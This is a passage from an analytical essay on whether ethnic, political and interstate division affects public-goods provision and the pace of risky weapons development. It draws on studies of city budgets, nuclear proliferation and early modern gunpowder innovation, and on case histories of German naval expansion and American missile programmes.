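The coefficient on fractionalisation was −0.083, which is the predicted change in the road share if the index rose from 0 to 1. With five groups the index can't exceed 0.8, so a more realistic comparison is between a city at 0.12 and one at 0.46, which are one standard deviation below and above the average. The difference of 0.34, multiplied by −0.083, gives −0.028, so the more diverse city would spend 2.8 percentage points less of its budget on roads, about a quarter of the average share. The margin of error runs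 from about 2.0 to 3.7 points. In a similar regression for dollars per resident, the same difference in the index lowers predicted road spending by about $13 a year, compared with an average of $81.

That is a sizeable effect, but the whole equation explains only about 13% of the variation between cities. The results for other services, with all the controls included, were mixed:

| Share of spending | Cities | Metropolitan areas | Urban counties |
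| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roads | −0.083 | −0.058 | −0.055 |
| Education | no data | −0.174 | −0.103 |
| Sewers and rubbish | −0.079 | no data | no data |
| Fire protection | −0.004 (not significant) | no data | no data |
| Police | 0.099 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Health | no data | 0.269 | 0.125 |

Fire protection is probably the closest of these services to the regulation of dangerous technology. Its share of the budget was unrelated to diversity, and fire spending per resident was higher in more diverse cities. Sewers also protect people from a shared hazard, and sewers' share of the budget was lower in more diverse cities. But those cities spent more in total, and their sewer spending per resident was not significantly lower. This table gives little support to the idea that division reduces spending on protective services in particular.

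A bigger worry is that diverse cities may differ from others in ways the controls miss. Alesina and colleagues addressed this by comparing counties in 1960 with the same counties in 1990, which removes the effect of anything permanent about a county. The coefficients for roads and education were still negative and significant without controls, but both were close to zero with all the controls. They put more trust in the comparison between places, partly because the older data were poor and the index had barely moved, with a median change of only 0.04 over thirty years. That is a reasonable defence of the original finding, but it leaves open whether a place that becomes more diverse will cut its public goods.

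Gisselquist, Leiderer and Niño-Zarazúa (2016) report in *Ethnic Heterogeneity and Public Goods Provision in Zambia* that the American results weakened when Gisselquist re-examined the data and allowed for differences between states, which have their own rules about who pays for what. She also found that more diverse places spent more on education per child, whereas Alesina and colleagues had reported lower spending per pupil in diverse counties. Because the sign of the result depends on the choice of controls and denominators, it is a weak basis for predictions about nuclear safety.

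About 92% of the American cities studied had a white majority, and Alesina and colleagues say their findings mainly describe how such cities respond to larger minorities. A country whose largest groups are similar in size might behave differently.

### Why cooperation fails in some places

Budget figures can't show why diverse communities provide fewer public goods. Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007), in *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, used experimental games in Kampala, Uganda, to investigate. They recruited 300 people from a poor and ethnically mixed area where rubbish collection, security and the upkeep of storm drains depend almost entirely on voluntary contributions. Participants played several games, each isolating one possible cause, sometimes with a partner from their own ethnic group and sometimes with one from another.

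The games provided no evidence for the explanation in Alesina and colleagues' model, that ethnic groups want different things. People were also no more generous towards their own group, and there was only weak evidence that partners from the same group worked together more productively. But in similar situations where a partner could expect cooperation, people cooperated with members of their own group but not with members of other groups. Members of the same group were also more closely linked through social networks, which would make it easier to find and punish someone who shirked.

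This resembles the assurance game, in which restraint is worthwhile only for those who expect it from others. A factory owner who assumes that owners from another group will ignore the safety rules has less reason to follow them. If that is the main obstacle, an inspector who fines violators from every group could solve much of the problem without making the groups like each other. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Ethnic Identity, Collective Action and Conflict*, a summary of the project, also expresses hope that norms of reciprocity are easier to change than deep antipathies. It says these norms allow people in homogeneous communities to take risks, but it is referring to the risk that a partner will cheat, which is very different from exposing strangers to a disaster.

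In Zambia, Gisselquist and colleagues found a "diversity dividend" for some outcomes. They studied 68 districts between 2004 and 2009, leaving out the four cities because cities tend to be richer and more diverse. In the raw data, more fractionalised districts had more health-centre staff per person (a correlation of 0.47), more fully immunised infants (0.44) and fewer underweight children (−0.49). However, they also had fewer hospital and clinic beds. The researchers report that their results held up across a variety of models.

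Zambia's government is highly centralised, and local councils accounted for less than 5% of public spending. The study therefore can't show whether divided voters refuse to pay for services. It shows that diverse communities can make good use of services that somebody else funds, which may be closer to the situation of a local safety office under a national regulator.

Most of the disagreement in this literature is between studies of different levels of government. According to Gisselquist and colleagues, comparisons between countries fairly consistently link diversity to worse public services, while comparisons within countries do not. Gerring and others found that diversity was harmful across 36 developing countries but associated with better outcomes within them. National governments usually regulate reactors and weapons laboratories, so the discouraging national results are more relevant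 here than the encouraging local ones.

But national comparisons are also the hardest to interpret. Wimmer (2015) argues that countries that inherited weak states ended up both more diverse and worse at providing public services, and that diversity didn't cause the poor services. Strong states had centuries to build roads and courts, and they could also have spread a single language in that time. If he is right, a diverse country with a capable government should regulate dangerous technology just as well as a homogeneous one.

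The effect of diversity also depends on relations between groups. Gisselquist and colleagues cite a comparison in which diversity harmed public goods in Kenya, where ethnic identity was strong relative to national identity, but not in Tanzania, where national identity was strong relative to ethnic identity. They suggest calling the effect a "division debit" rather than the usual "diversity debit". Artiles (2026), in *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development*, notes that most studies still find that diversity has corrosive effects, but describes a case in Peru where groups that had long exchanged crops to their mutual benefit went on cooperating and trading.

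### Pollution and energy

Environmental damage is closer to technological risk, because it often comes from industry and spreads to people who had no say in it. *Environmental Performance in Socially Fragmented Countries* (Papyrakis, 2013) found that ethnic and religious division were both associated with worse environmental quality, whether division was measured as fractionalisation or polarisation. Polarisation had the larger effect on some outcomes.

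The university's press release, *Environmental performance affected by ethnicity and religion* (2012), says that Papyrakis used data on 127 countries from 1960 to 2006 and that religious diversity did more harm than ethnic diversity. His three main outcomes were the cost of carbon dioxide damage as a share of national income, reliance on clean energy, and adjusted net savings, which are a country's savings plus its education spending, minus pollution damage and the natural resources it has used up.

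None of these measures captures a government's willingness to gamble on a dangerous technology. One may even make less risky countries look riskier, because Papyrakis counted nuclear power as clean energy, which makes sense in a study of carbon emissions. A divided country that fails to build reactors because its regions can't agree on where to put them would get a worse environmental score, even though it avoided the risk of a reactor accident.

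Adjusted net savings mostly measures how well a country provides for its future, so it fits the idea that divided governments leave costs to their successors. According to the press release, for example, Tanzania invests 11% less for the future than more homogeneous Madagascar. Yet diversity seemed to do no harm to local public goods in Tanzania. Tanzanian villages may cooperate well while the national government saves too little, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a comparison of two countries as an estimate of diversity's effect.

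### Military budgets

Total military spending is an imperfect measure of how hard a government races, because it includes spending that has nothing to do with the race. A government that fears a rebellion, for example, may raise its military budget to hire soldiers and buy rifles and armoured cars. Only spending on the race itself, such as on laboratories and test ranges, adds to technological risk.

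In the United States, more diverse places spent a larger share of their budgets on policing. But diversity also had a correlation of 0.48 with violent crime across cities, and Alesina and colleagues say that controlling for crime would reduce the effect. A link between ethnic division and military spending could likewise reflect civil wars or the fear of them. A study relevant to technology races would have to separate spending on weapons research from spending on soldiers' pay and internal security, and many governments keep those figures secret.

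A finding that divided countries spend less would be just as ambiguous. Their governments might be cautious, or too poor and deadlocked to buy what they want.

### Who tries to build nuclear weapons?

Studying nuclear weapons avoids some of these difficulties, since a government must deliberately decide to pursue a technology that endangers other countries. In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Jo and Gartzke (2007) analysed separately whether countries had a weapons programme and whether they possessed the weapons. One explanation they considered was domestic unrest, because a troubled government might want a bomb to impress or distract its people. They concluded that claims about the influence of domestic politics on proliferation are much exaggerated.

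Way and Weeks (2012) describe a surprising consensus in this research that domestic political institutions explain little about which countries seek nuclear weapons, although they challenge it. But institutions are different from divisions, and a country's democracy score doesn't show whether its parties hate each other. Unrest is a closer measure of division, but a failing economy can also cause riots and strikes, and a deeply divided police state may have no unrest.

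Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested whether the variables used in such studies also improve prediction. A model can fit past cases by picking up coincidences, and then fail on cases it hasn't seen. Bell found that most of the variables don't explain the existing pattern well, and that even fewer help to predict it. He concluded that the literature's findings are more tentative than scholars usually think. Solingen, in *More Noise than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, agreed that most quantitative studies explain and predict poorly.

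The data are too poor to establish either that divided countries race harder or that domestic politics hardly matters. Bell's result weakens the second claim, because that claim came from the same kind of regression, but it doesn't restore support for the first.

Division may also lead countries to seek weapons in ways that these studies would miss. Some political scientists argue that leaders who once rebelled against their own state are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. If so, a civil conflict could affect a country's choices decades later through the former rebels it brought to power, even if the population had since become more united.

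### Why the data can't settle the question

Nuclear weapons programmes have been very rare. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) lists 21 countries that had one. India, Yugoslavia and Iran each stopped and started again, which makes 24 starts. The accompanying data on countries' capacity to build the weapons cover 8,278 country-years (one country observed for one year). A forecaster who always predicted that no programme would begin that year would be right about 99.7% of the time but would miss every start.

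With only 21 nuclear programmes to study, more divided countries could be twice as likely to have one and the difference could easily go undetected. Suppose the world's countries were split into a more divided half and a more united half, and 13 of the 21 programmes fell in the more divided half. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time. It would have to reach 16 to 5 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Adding controls for wealth, rivals and alliances makes the problem worse.

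Researchers also disagree about which programmes to count. Jo and Gartzke leave out Egypt, which never acquired the large reactors needed to produce plutonium. Another list they mention includes Egypt, along with countries such as Canada, Italy, Norway and Switzerland that supposedly tried and gave up. Their own entry for Yugoslavia dates the programme from 1948 in the heading and from 1953 in the text. With so few cases, a handful of decisions like these could change a study's result.

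Measures of division hardly change over time. Argentina and Brazil both began nuclear weapons programmes in the late 1970s and ended them in 1990, with much the same ethnic mix throughout. An ethnic index can't explain why a government started in one year and stopped in another. It could only help to explain why some countries are more inclined to start than others, but countries also differ in wealth, size, history and neighbours.

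Wars and borders are particularly troublesome because they affect both how divided a country is and how it arms. Wimmer found that a history of warfare helped states to form. A state built by war may have become more uniform, and it may also have a strong army and dangerous enemies. A regression could then show united countries arming more even if unity did not affect the decision. Partition creates a similar problem. The division of Korea produced two ethnically homogeneous states with a hostile border between them, and both are on Jo and Gartzke's list. Neither counts as divided on the usual indices, although a split within one people created their rivalry.

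Causation may also run backwards. A secret weapons programme can lead to sanctions and shortages, which can provoke protests. Researchers who measure unrest after the programme began might then mistake a consequence for a cause.

### A study that could test the claim

A better study would need more cases than nuclear weapons provide. It could include chemical and biological weapons, long-range missiles, reactors, and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. For every country able to develop one of these, researchers would record whether it did, how fast it moved, and what it spent on testing and inspection. They would need to keep these outcomes separate, because a divided government might start fewer projects but supervise them badly.

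The world has more than 400 working power reactors, but they are in only about 30 countries, so their safety records would not be 400 independent tests of the effect of national division. Researchers would have to track changes in division within each country, using surveys of how its groups feel about each other and records of which groups control the army, the ministries and the budget. They would take these measurements before each project began.

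Researchers would also need changes in division that were unrelated to the technology, and close elections could provide some. They could compare places where a hostile opposition barely won the power to block the government with places where it barely failed to. These places should be similar in most other respects, including the foreign threats they face, so a later difference in their projects or precautions would be much better evidence than a difference between, say, Sweden and Pakistan.

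The competing hypotheses predict different results. If division makes societies race harder, places where hostile factions gained power should start dangerous projects more often or rush the ones they have. If division paralyses governments, those places should start fewer projects and also neglect inspection. If objectors restrain reckless governments, those places should start fewer projects and take better precautions with those they start. The researchers should publish these predictions in advance and set aside some countries for a final test. If knowing how hostile a country's factions are doesn't improve forecasts for the countries set aside, the study will have the same problem that Bell found in research on nuclear weapons.

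## Did Europe's division into rival states speed up its weapons technology?

Nuclear weapons programmes are few and recent, but states have raced to improve guns for about seven centuries. Gunpowder and firearms came from China, yet by the late 1600s western Europeans had better artillery, muskets and warships than anyone else. One explanation, dating back to the eighteenth century, is that Europe was divided into many states that fought one another constantly, while a single empire usually ruled China.

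The claim that rivalry between Europe's states sped up their weapons technology is probably the oldest argument that fragmentation speeds up dangerous technology. In its simplest form it can't be right, because war was common almost everywhere. Scheidel (2017) makes this point in a review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), in which the economic historian Philip Hoffman tries to work out what was different about Europe's wars.

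### A tournament between kings

Hoffman had set out his model in an earlier article, *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012). He calls it a tournament, a competition in which the winner takes a prize and the loser gets nothing. In outline:

1. Two rulers each decide whether to pay a fixed cost b, for example to set up an army, a navy and a tax office.
2. If only one of them pays, that ruler takes the prize P without a fight.
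3. If both pay, they go to war, and each ruler's chance of winning is that ruler's share of the total effort, as in the contests described earlier. A unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂.
4. Fighting teaches both sides how to improve their weapons and tactics. The more effort they make, the more they are likely to learn, and each can copy the other's improvements before the next war.

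If both fight, total effort is P/(c₁ + c₂), and the first ruler's chance of winning is c₂/(c₁ + c₂). A ruler with probability p of winning expects to gain P × p² after paying for the effort, so fighting is worthwhile only if P × p² exceeds b.

The table below uses a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 20. For illustration, each unit of effort has a 1% chance of producing an important improvement.

| Cost of effort to each ruler | Weaker ruler's expected gain, before the fixed cost | Total effort | Chance of an improvement |
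| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 25 | 50 | 39% |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 22% |
| 1 and 2 | 11 | 0 (weaker ruler stays out) | 0% |

All three rows describe a region divided between two rulers, but only the first has both frequent war and heavy spending. In the second, taxes are harder to raise, so the rulers put half as much effort into fighting. In the third, the rulers are so unequal that the weaker one gives way without a fight, so neither learns anything about guns.

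### Why division was not enough

Hoffman's book lists four conditions for the rapid improvement of gunpowder weapons:

1. Rulers fight often, which requires a valuable prize, low fixed costs and evenly matched opponents.
2. They can raise large sums for war at a low political cost.
3. They spend the money on gunpowder weapons instead of older ones.
4. They can easily adopt each other's improvements.

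Insight Turkey's 2017 review of the book quotes his conclusion that western Europe was unusual in meeting all four, and in doing so without interruption.

Other divided regions failed to meet at least one of these conditions. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman, 2011) argues that eighteenth-century India had plenty of military rivalry, but its rulers found it too politically difficult to raise taxes and centralise their collection. South-east Asia in the eighteenth century and Latin America in the nineteenth also had rival armies but little innovation.

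European kings also had unusual reasons to fight. Their families had brought them up to seek glory in war, and Hoffman argues that the rulers of major states risked little personally if they lost. Their subjects paid the taxes and suffered most of the deaths. The regions in the earlier laboratory example had a similar incentive.

### How fast did guns improve?

Few statistics on weapons survive from before 1800, so Hoffman used prices. If the price of a cannon falls relative to the cost of the labor, metal and wood that go into it, gun makers must be getting more out of the same inputs. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity. As a check, he also compared the prices of weapons with those of civilian goods made in a similar way: spades in England and nails in France.

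The table gives his estimates of productivity growth, in per cent per year.

| Weapon | Period | Compared with inputs | Compared with spades or nails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 (not significant) | 0.4 (not significant) |
| French gunpowder | 1359–1765 | no estimate | 0.3 |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
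| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| English gunpowder | 1515–1791 | no estimate | 0.8 |

These rates are low by modern standards but high for the time, since productivity in most pre-industrial economies rose by 0.1% a year or less. The cost of a weapon relative to its inputs halves in about 115 years if productivity rises by 0.6% a year, compared with almost 700 years at 0.1%.

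The individual estimates are shaky. The comparison of English muskets with spades rests on seven prices, and the one for English artillery rests on ten. French cannon became cheaper partly because founders switched from bronze to cast iron in the seventeenth century. Iron cost a quarter to a third as much per kilogram, but iron guns had to be heavier because they were more likely to explode. Hoffman measured French cannon prices by weight, so his figures probably overstate the saving from the switch to iron.

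On the other hand, the prices leave out most improvements in quality. Around 1600, a French infantryman with a matchlock musket could attempt about one shot a minute, and half of his shots misfired. Only about 40% of infantrymen carried a gun, and the rest had pikes, so the average was 0.2 successful shots per minute per infantryman. By 1750, every infantryman had a flintlock and could attempt three shots a minute, of which a third misfired, so the average had risen to two. This tenfold rise amounts to 1.5% a year, and hardly any of it appears in the price data.

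The fastest growth Hoffman found was 3% a year, for handguns that the city of Frankfurt bought between 1399 and 1431. Metalworkers there were learning to make the guns with less copper. Early cannon often exploded and maimed their gunners, so Hoffman supposes that the smiths were very nervous about thinning the metal. This is a small example of the safety-speed trade-off, except that the smiths risked safety to cut costs rather than to move faster. A burst barrel endangered the person holding the gun, not people in other cities.

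These figures can't establish that weapons improved faster in Europe than elsewhere. Hoffman could not calculate growth rates for China, India or the Ottoman Empire because too few prices survive. He found two estimates of Chinese musket prices, from 1619 and 1630, which suggest that muskets cost three to nine times as much relative to food in China as in France and England. Much of that gap is due to cheaper food in China. In silver, the 1619 musket cost about twice as much as an English one, while rice cost about a third as much per calorie as English flour.

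The direction of trade is better evidence of Europe's lead. Asian rulers from the Ottoman Empire to China hired European gun founders and officers, while hardly any expertise in gunpowder weapons travelled the other way. After the battle of Lepanto, Venetian founders judged that captured Ottoman cannon were fit only to melt down, and even then the founders had to add better metal.

### China when united and when divided

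Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, asked why China was so often a single state. Between AD 0 and 1800, one authority ruled the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for a total of 1,008 years. Europe had 37 states in 600 and 114 in 1300.

Ko and colleagues attribute China's unity and Europe's division to geography. China faced one severe threat, from steppe nomads to its north. Small states could not afford to defend themselves against it, so they tended to merge or fall to a larger one. Europe faced weaker threats from several directions, which separate states could handle better than a distant capital. In their estimates, each extra nomadic attack per decade was associated with a long-run rise of 6.3 to 8.3 percentage points in the probability that China was unified. China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade, which corresponds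 to a rise of about 16 to 21 points.

The threat from the steppe makes the comparison with Europe harder to interpret, because it gave China a reason both to unite and to invest in cavalry and walls. Slow-loading guns were of little use against mounted archers who could retreat into the grasslands. According to EH.Net's review of Hoffman's book, China's tax rates were also low, and defence against nomads took money away from the navy. China might therefore have neglected guns even if it had stayed divided, as long as its main enemies rode horses.

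Comparing China with itself at different times avoids part of this problem. The historian Tonio Andrade does this in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) and argues that China developed gunpowder weapons fastest when wars were frequent and dangerous. The Song dynasty (960–1279) fought powerful rivals, including the Jin and later the Mongols. Soldiers in these wars used gunpowder arrows, iron-cased bombs and the fire lance, a tube that sprayed flame and was an ancestor of the gun. Rival warlords later used guns on a large scale in the fighting that brought the Ming dynasty to power in 1368.

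But the Ming also innovated after they had united the country. In the sixteenth century, Chinese gun makers copied and adapted Portuguese cannon, and Chinese commanders drilled musketeers to fire in turns. The empire was still one state, but it fought pirates, Japanese armies in Korea and eventually the Manchus. Andrade argues that China fell decisively behind much later, during what he calls the Great Qing Peace of 1760 to 1839, when its army had little practice against serious opponents. Britain defeated China soon afterwards in the First Opium War.

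If Andrade is right, frequent war against capable enemies matters more than the number of states. Division makes such wars more likely, but a united empire can fight them too, and small states can live in peace.

### Japan and the gun

Japan is another test case because it went from division to unity within a few decades. When Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns in 1543, regional lords had long been fighting civil wars. Japanese smiths soon made the guns in large numbers. Hoffman credits Japan with discovering volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading, about twenty years before western Europeans did.

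Toyotomi Hideyoshi completed the unification of Japan in 1590, but the fighting didn't end at once. His armies invaded Korea with guns two years later. After his death, the Tokugawa family took control and defeated its last major rivals in 1615. Japan then had no large wars for more than two centuries after the 1630s, and its soldiers were still using matchlocks long after Europeans had adopted flintlocks.

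The best-known version of this story is Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin argued that the Japanese deliberately went back from guns to swords, partly because the warrior class saw the sword as more honourable and beautiful. He drew the hopeful conclusion that people can choose to abandon an advanced weapon.

The main objection is that the Japanese never gave up the gun. Lords kept arsenals, warriors studied gunnery, and farmers used guns to drive wild boar and deer from their fields. Both sides used guns in the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. The government restricted who could make and own them, but it had just won a civil war and had an obvious reason to keep weapons from potential rebels, whether or not it preferred swords. Without wars, its armies had little reason to pay for better guns. Japan rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

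Japan therefore fits Hoffman's model better than Perrin's account. The race stopped because one side had won, so it is a poor precedent for rivals agreeing to hold back. Guns also helped to unify Japan, which shows that weapons technology can change how divided a region is, an effect that a study treating division only as a cause would miss.

### Other explanations for Europe's lead

The evidence covers only a few regions, and Hoffman knew which of them had taken the lead in weapons technology when he built the model. Each exception has its own explanation: India's rulers couldn't raise taxes, China fought nomads, and Japan united. All three explanations are plausible, but a theory with four conditions can easily fit about half a dozen past cases. It would be more convincing if someone used it to predict which European states improved their guns fastest, or in which decades, before looking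 at gun prices.

Ko and colleagues mention research that credits Europe's growth to other differences from Asia: better education, later marriage, institutions that relied less on religion, and higher social status for inventors. Capital may also have been cheaper in Europe, which would have helped the makers of expensive weapons such as cannon. Some scholars think political division helped in a more peaceful way, because thinkers in trouble with one ruler could move to another state. On that view, fragmentation encouraged new ideas in general, and better guns were partly a by-product.

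Rivalry between European states still gave rulers a strong reason to buy better guns and a way to find out which ones worked. But the evidence that Europe's guns improved quickly during centuries of rivalry is much stronger than the evidence that rivalry caused the improvement.

### Divided from each other, united at home

Even if Hoffman is right about the cause, his argument concerns division between rival states. It implies that division within a state was a disadvantage, because the successful states raised taxes, centralised their finances and built large consolidated armies. Political obstacles to these changes, like those in India, would have slowed those states down.

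Poland-Lithuania shows the danger of falling behind. A single member of its parliament could veto all of a session's laws, and the country kept a small army while its neighbours built large ones. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided its territory among themselves between 1772 and 1795. This fits the paralysis hypothesis, but the Dutch Republic is a counterexample. Its provinces guarded their independence and its people followed different religions, yet its commanders pioneered the drilling of musketeers in the 1590s. The provinces did, however, agree on how to pay for war.

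It is also unclear whether European rulers could have avoided the risks they took. They would all have saved money by arming less, but a ruler who disarmed alone might have seen his country partitioned, as Poland was. Many of their wars, however, were for glory or territory and were easier to avoid. Hoffman believes that the damage from war outweighed the economic gains from a more productive arms industry.

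Faster weapons development did not necessarily mean worse disasters. Ko and colleagues count five wars in China before 1750 that killed more than five million people, compared with two in Europe. Europe fought more often, but the collapse of one of its states usually left the others standing, whereas the fall of a Chinese dynasty could bring down the government of the whole country. The death tolls are very uncertain, and most of the victims died of disease and hunger. Political division can limit how far a collapse spreads only if the weapons do limited damage, which was true of muskets but would not be true of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

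## Did domestic rivalries drive naval, nuclear and biological weapons programmes?

Rivalries inside governments shaped several famous weapons programmes after 1898, but they rarely explain why a country wanted the weapon. Officials in these programmes left far more minutes, budgets and memoirs than Europe's early modern kings, so historians can sometimes tell who backed a weapon and what they hoped to gain from it at home.

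| Case | Division | Risk taken | Main competing explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German battleships, 1898–1914 | Owners of land and industry against socialists; crown against parliament | An arms race with Britain | Strategy, status and the navy's own ambitions |
| American missiles, 1955–61 | Army against Air Force; Democrats against Republicans | Duplicate missiles and a larger nuclear force | Fear of a Soviet lead, with little information |
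| South Africa, 1974–91 | White minority against black majority | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | War in Angola and isolation |
| Wartime Japan | Army against navy | Two small atomic projects | Too little uranium and industry |
| Soviet Union from about 1971 | Officials and scientists competing for money, with no open opposition | A secret biological weapons programme | Fear of the United States and China |

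Japan and the Soviet Union are in the table because they count against the claim that divided societies race harder.

### Battleships and German class politics

In 1898 the German parliament, the Reichstag, approved a large battle fleet planned by Rear Admiral Alfred Tirpitz, the head of the Imperial Navy Office. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the programme comprised 19 high-seas battleships, 8 coastal battleships and 42 cruisers, at a cost of 58 million marks a year for seven years. A second law in 1900 roughly doubled the planned battle fleet, and additions followed in 1906, 1908 and 1912. The danger was that Britain, which depended on its navy for food and defence, would respond by building more ships and finding allies against Germany, as it did.

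In a dissertation finished in 1930, the historian Eckart Kehr traced the German fleet to a bargain between two groups that didn't much like each other. Industrialists wanted orders for steel and ships. Landowners wanted tariffs on imported grain, which made food more expensive and annoyed the countries that bought German exports. Each group accepted the other's demand, and the bargain kept them together against the growing Social Democratic Party. The fleet also gave the rest of the public a patriotic cause. Jack Snyder's theory of coalitions among narrow interests follows much the same logic. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* calls Kehr's book "enormously influential".

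The 1898 vote on the first navy law fits Kehr's argument only partly. The law passed by 212 to 139 with 46 abstentions, and the Conservatives, who spoke for the landowners, voted for it alongside the National Liberals, who were close to industry. But the law also needed votes from most of the Catholic Centre Party, whose voters included many peasants and workers. The Social Democrats had only about fifty seats, so most of the votes against came from other parties. A trade of ships for tariffs is also easier to believe for the second navy law than for the first, because the Reichstag did not raise the grain tariffs until 1902.

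Another interpretation puts the division between the crown and parliament. Weapons and Warfare says Tirpitz wanted an "iron budget" that the Reichstag could not cut, like the one the army had. He planned for the navy to build three large ships a year and replace each one after twenty years, which would give it a permanent fleet of 60 and let parliament vote only on additions. This interpretation explains the rigid schedule better than Kehr's does. It also suggests how the domestic quarrel made the race worse, because a programme designed to resist the Reichstag was also hard to slow down when Britain reacted.

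Neither interpretation rules out strategic motives. In 1897 Tirpitz called Britain Germany's most dangerous enemy, and he and his advisers thought that 60 battleships could defeat the Royal Navy. Later historians have also stressed status, since a great power of the 1890s was supposed to have battleships. The United States and Japan, whose domestic politics were very different, were building them too. Personal ambition also played a part. StrategyPage, reviewing a biography of Tirpitz, notes that building large warships gave him the power he sought, and that he often got his way by threatening to resign.

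Kehr's case is weakest on who was in charge. The navy office usually got its way with suppliers and made headway even against the firms that had a monopoly on armour plate, which would be odd if industrialists had been running the programme. The landowners were not reliable partners either. Naval spending rose 62%, from 259 million marks in 1906 to 419 million in 1909, partly because the navy had switched to bigger, dreadnought-type battleships. The government proposed a wider inheritance tax to pay for this, but the Conservatives helped to defeat it, and the chancellor resigned. The Strategy Bridge's *Primacy of Maritime Strategy in Naval Shipbuilding* concludes that domestic factors in imperial Germany could strengthen naval expansion or constrain it. I think that is right, and that Germany's divisions explain how Tirpitz won his votes better than they explain why he wanted the ships.

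### Thor and Jupiter

In the mid-1950s the United States developed two missiles for the same job, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. American planners expected the Soviet Union to have ballistic missiles before the first American intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) were ready, so they wanted a simpler weapon, with a range of about 1,500 miles, that could reach the Soviet Union from allied countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 1* dates the Air Force's contract for Thor to 27 December 1955. The Navy at first worked with the Army on Jupiter.

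The services had been quarrelling over missiles for a decade. An Air Force history from the U.S. Department of Defense describes a joint committee, set up in 1946, whose members defended their own services and resisted attempts to divide the projects among the services. The rivalry led to expensive duplication. Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles* reported that the Air Force's Matador and the Navy's Regulus had practically the same range, speed and explosive power, and that each had cost $200 million to develop.

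The government tried to stop the duplication. In November 1956 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, limited the Army to ground-to-ground missiles with a range of 200 miles, so the Army was developing a missile that it would not be allowed to fire. In 1957, Time reported, he told a committee of three, including the heads of the two rival programmes, to merge Jupiter and Thor into a single missile. The committee was still deliberating when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Six days later President Eisenhower approved both missiles. According to a record of the discussion in an online archive run by the human rights group ICAAD, he asked what difference it made which service carried out the test firings.

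So rivalry kept two programmes alive until the autumn of 1957, but a foreign shock saved the weaker one. There was also a sound reason to run two, since either might fail. If each design had an independent 60% chance of working, building both would raise the chance that at least one worked to 84%. The Air Force used the same reasoning for its own ICBMs, developing Titan in case Atlas failed. Even *The Great Missile Hoax*, a partisan article in Air & Space Forces Magazine in June 1957 that argued for dropping Jupiter, conceded that backing Jupiter and its rival had perhaps been logical in 1955.

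Jupiter, the duplicate missile, may have added to the danger. The United States put Thors in Britain, and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Both types stood above ground and needed fuelling before launch, so an enemy could easily destroy them, and they were most useful in a first strike. The Jupiters in Turkey became part of the bargaining in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But without Jupiter, the United States might have offered Turkey Thors instead.

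### The missile gap

The same services also disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that in late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, while the Air Force projected 500. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960.

The table shows later estimates of the number of launchers ready to fire ICBMs. The 1960 figures come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the revised ones from the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

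| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

The true number, according to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, was four.

Institutional interest can explain only part of the error in the estimates. The ranking is suspicious because the Air Force, which would get most of the money for new missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. But the CIA had no missiles to buy, and its 1960 figures were well above those of the Army and Navy. Even the lowest estimate for 1961 was more than twelve times too high.

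A lack of evidence explains much of the rest. The U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an intelligence estimate from August 1960, acknowledged that the agencies had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were producing missiles and could not positively identify any operational launch site beyond the test range. The agencies instead reasoned from what Soviet planners would want. Army intelligence objected that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to unrealistic overestimates. New reconnaissance in 1961 proved the Army right. The Air Force then cut its figure for 1961 by three quarters, but it was still at least twice everyone else's.

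Rivalry between the services also helped to correct the mistake, because the other services had their own intelligence officers, who had reason to challenge the Air Force. According to a U.S. Department of Defense history, an Army officer chaired a working group in early 1960 with members from the other services, the CIA and the National Security Agency. The group reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site, when the official estimate projected 35 missiles on launchers by mid-year. A permanent group then examined every location that the Air Force suspected.

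Party competition spread the higher numbers. Thielmann says the Air Force gained institutionally from inflated estimates and the Democrats gained politically from relying on them. In October 1960 their presidential candidate, John F. Kennedy, said the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* quotes a campaign remark in which he blamed budget cuts, mismanagement and "wasteful rivalries and jealousies". Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes that cast doubt on the gap, but the National Park Service explains that he couldn't publish them without revealing how much American spies could see.

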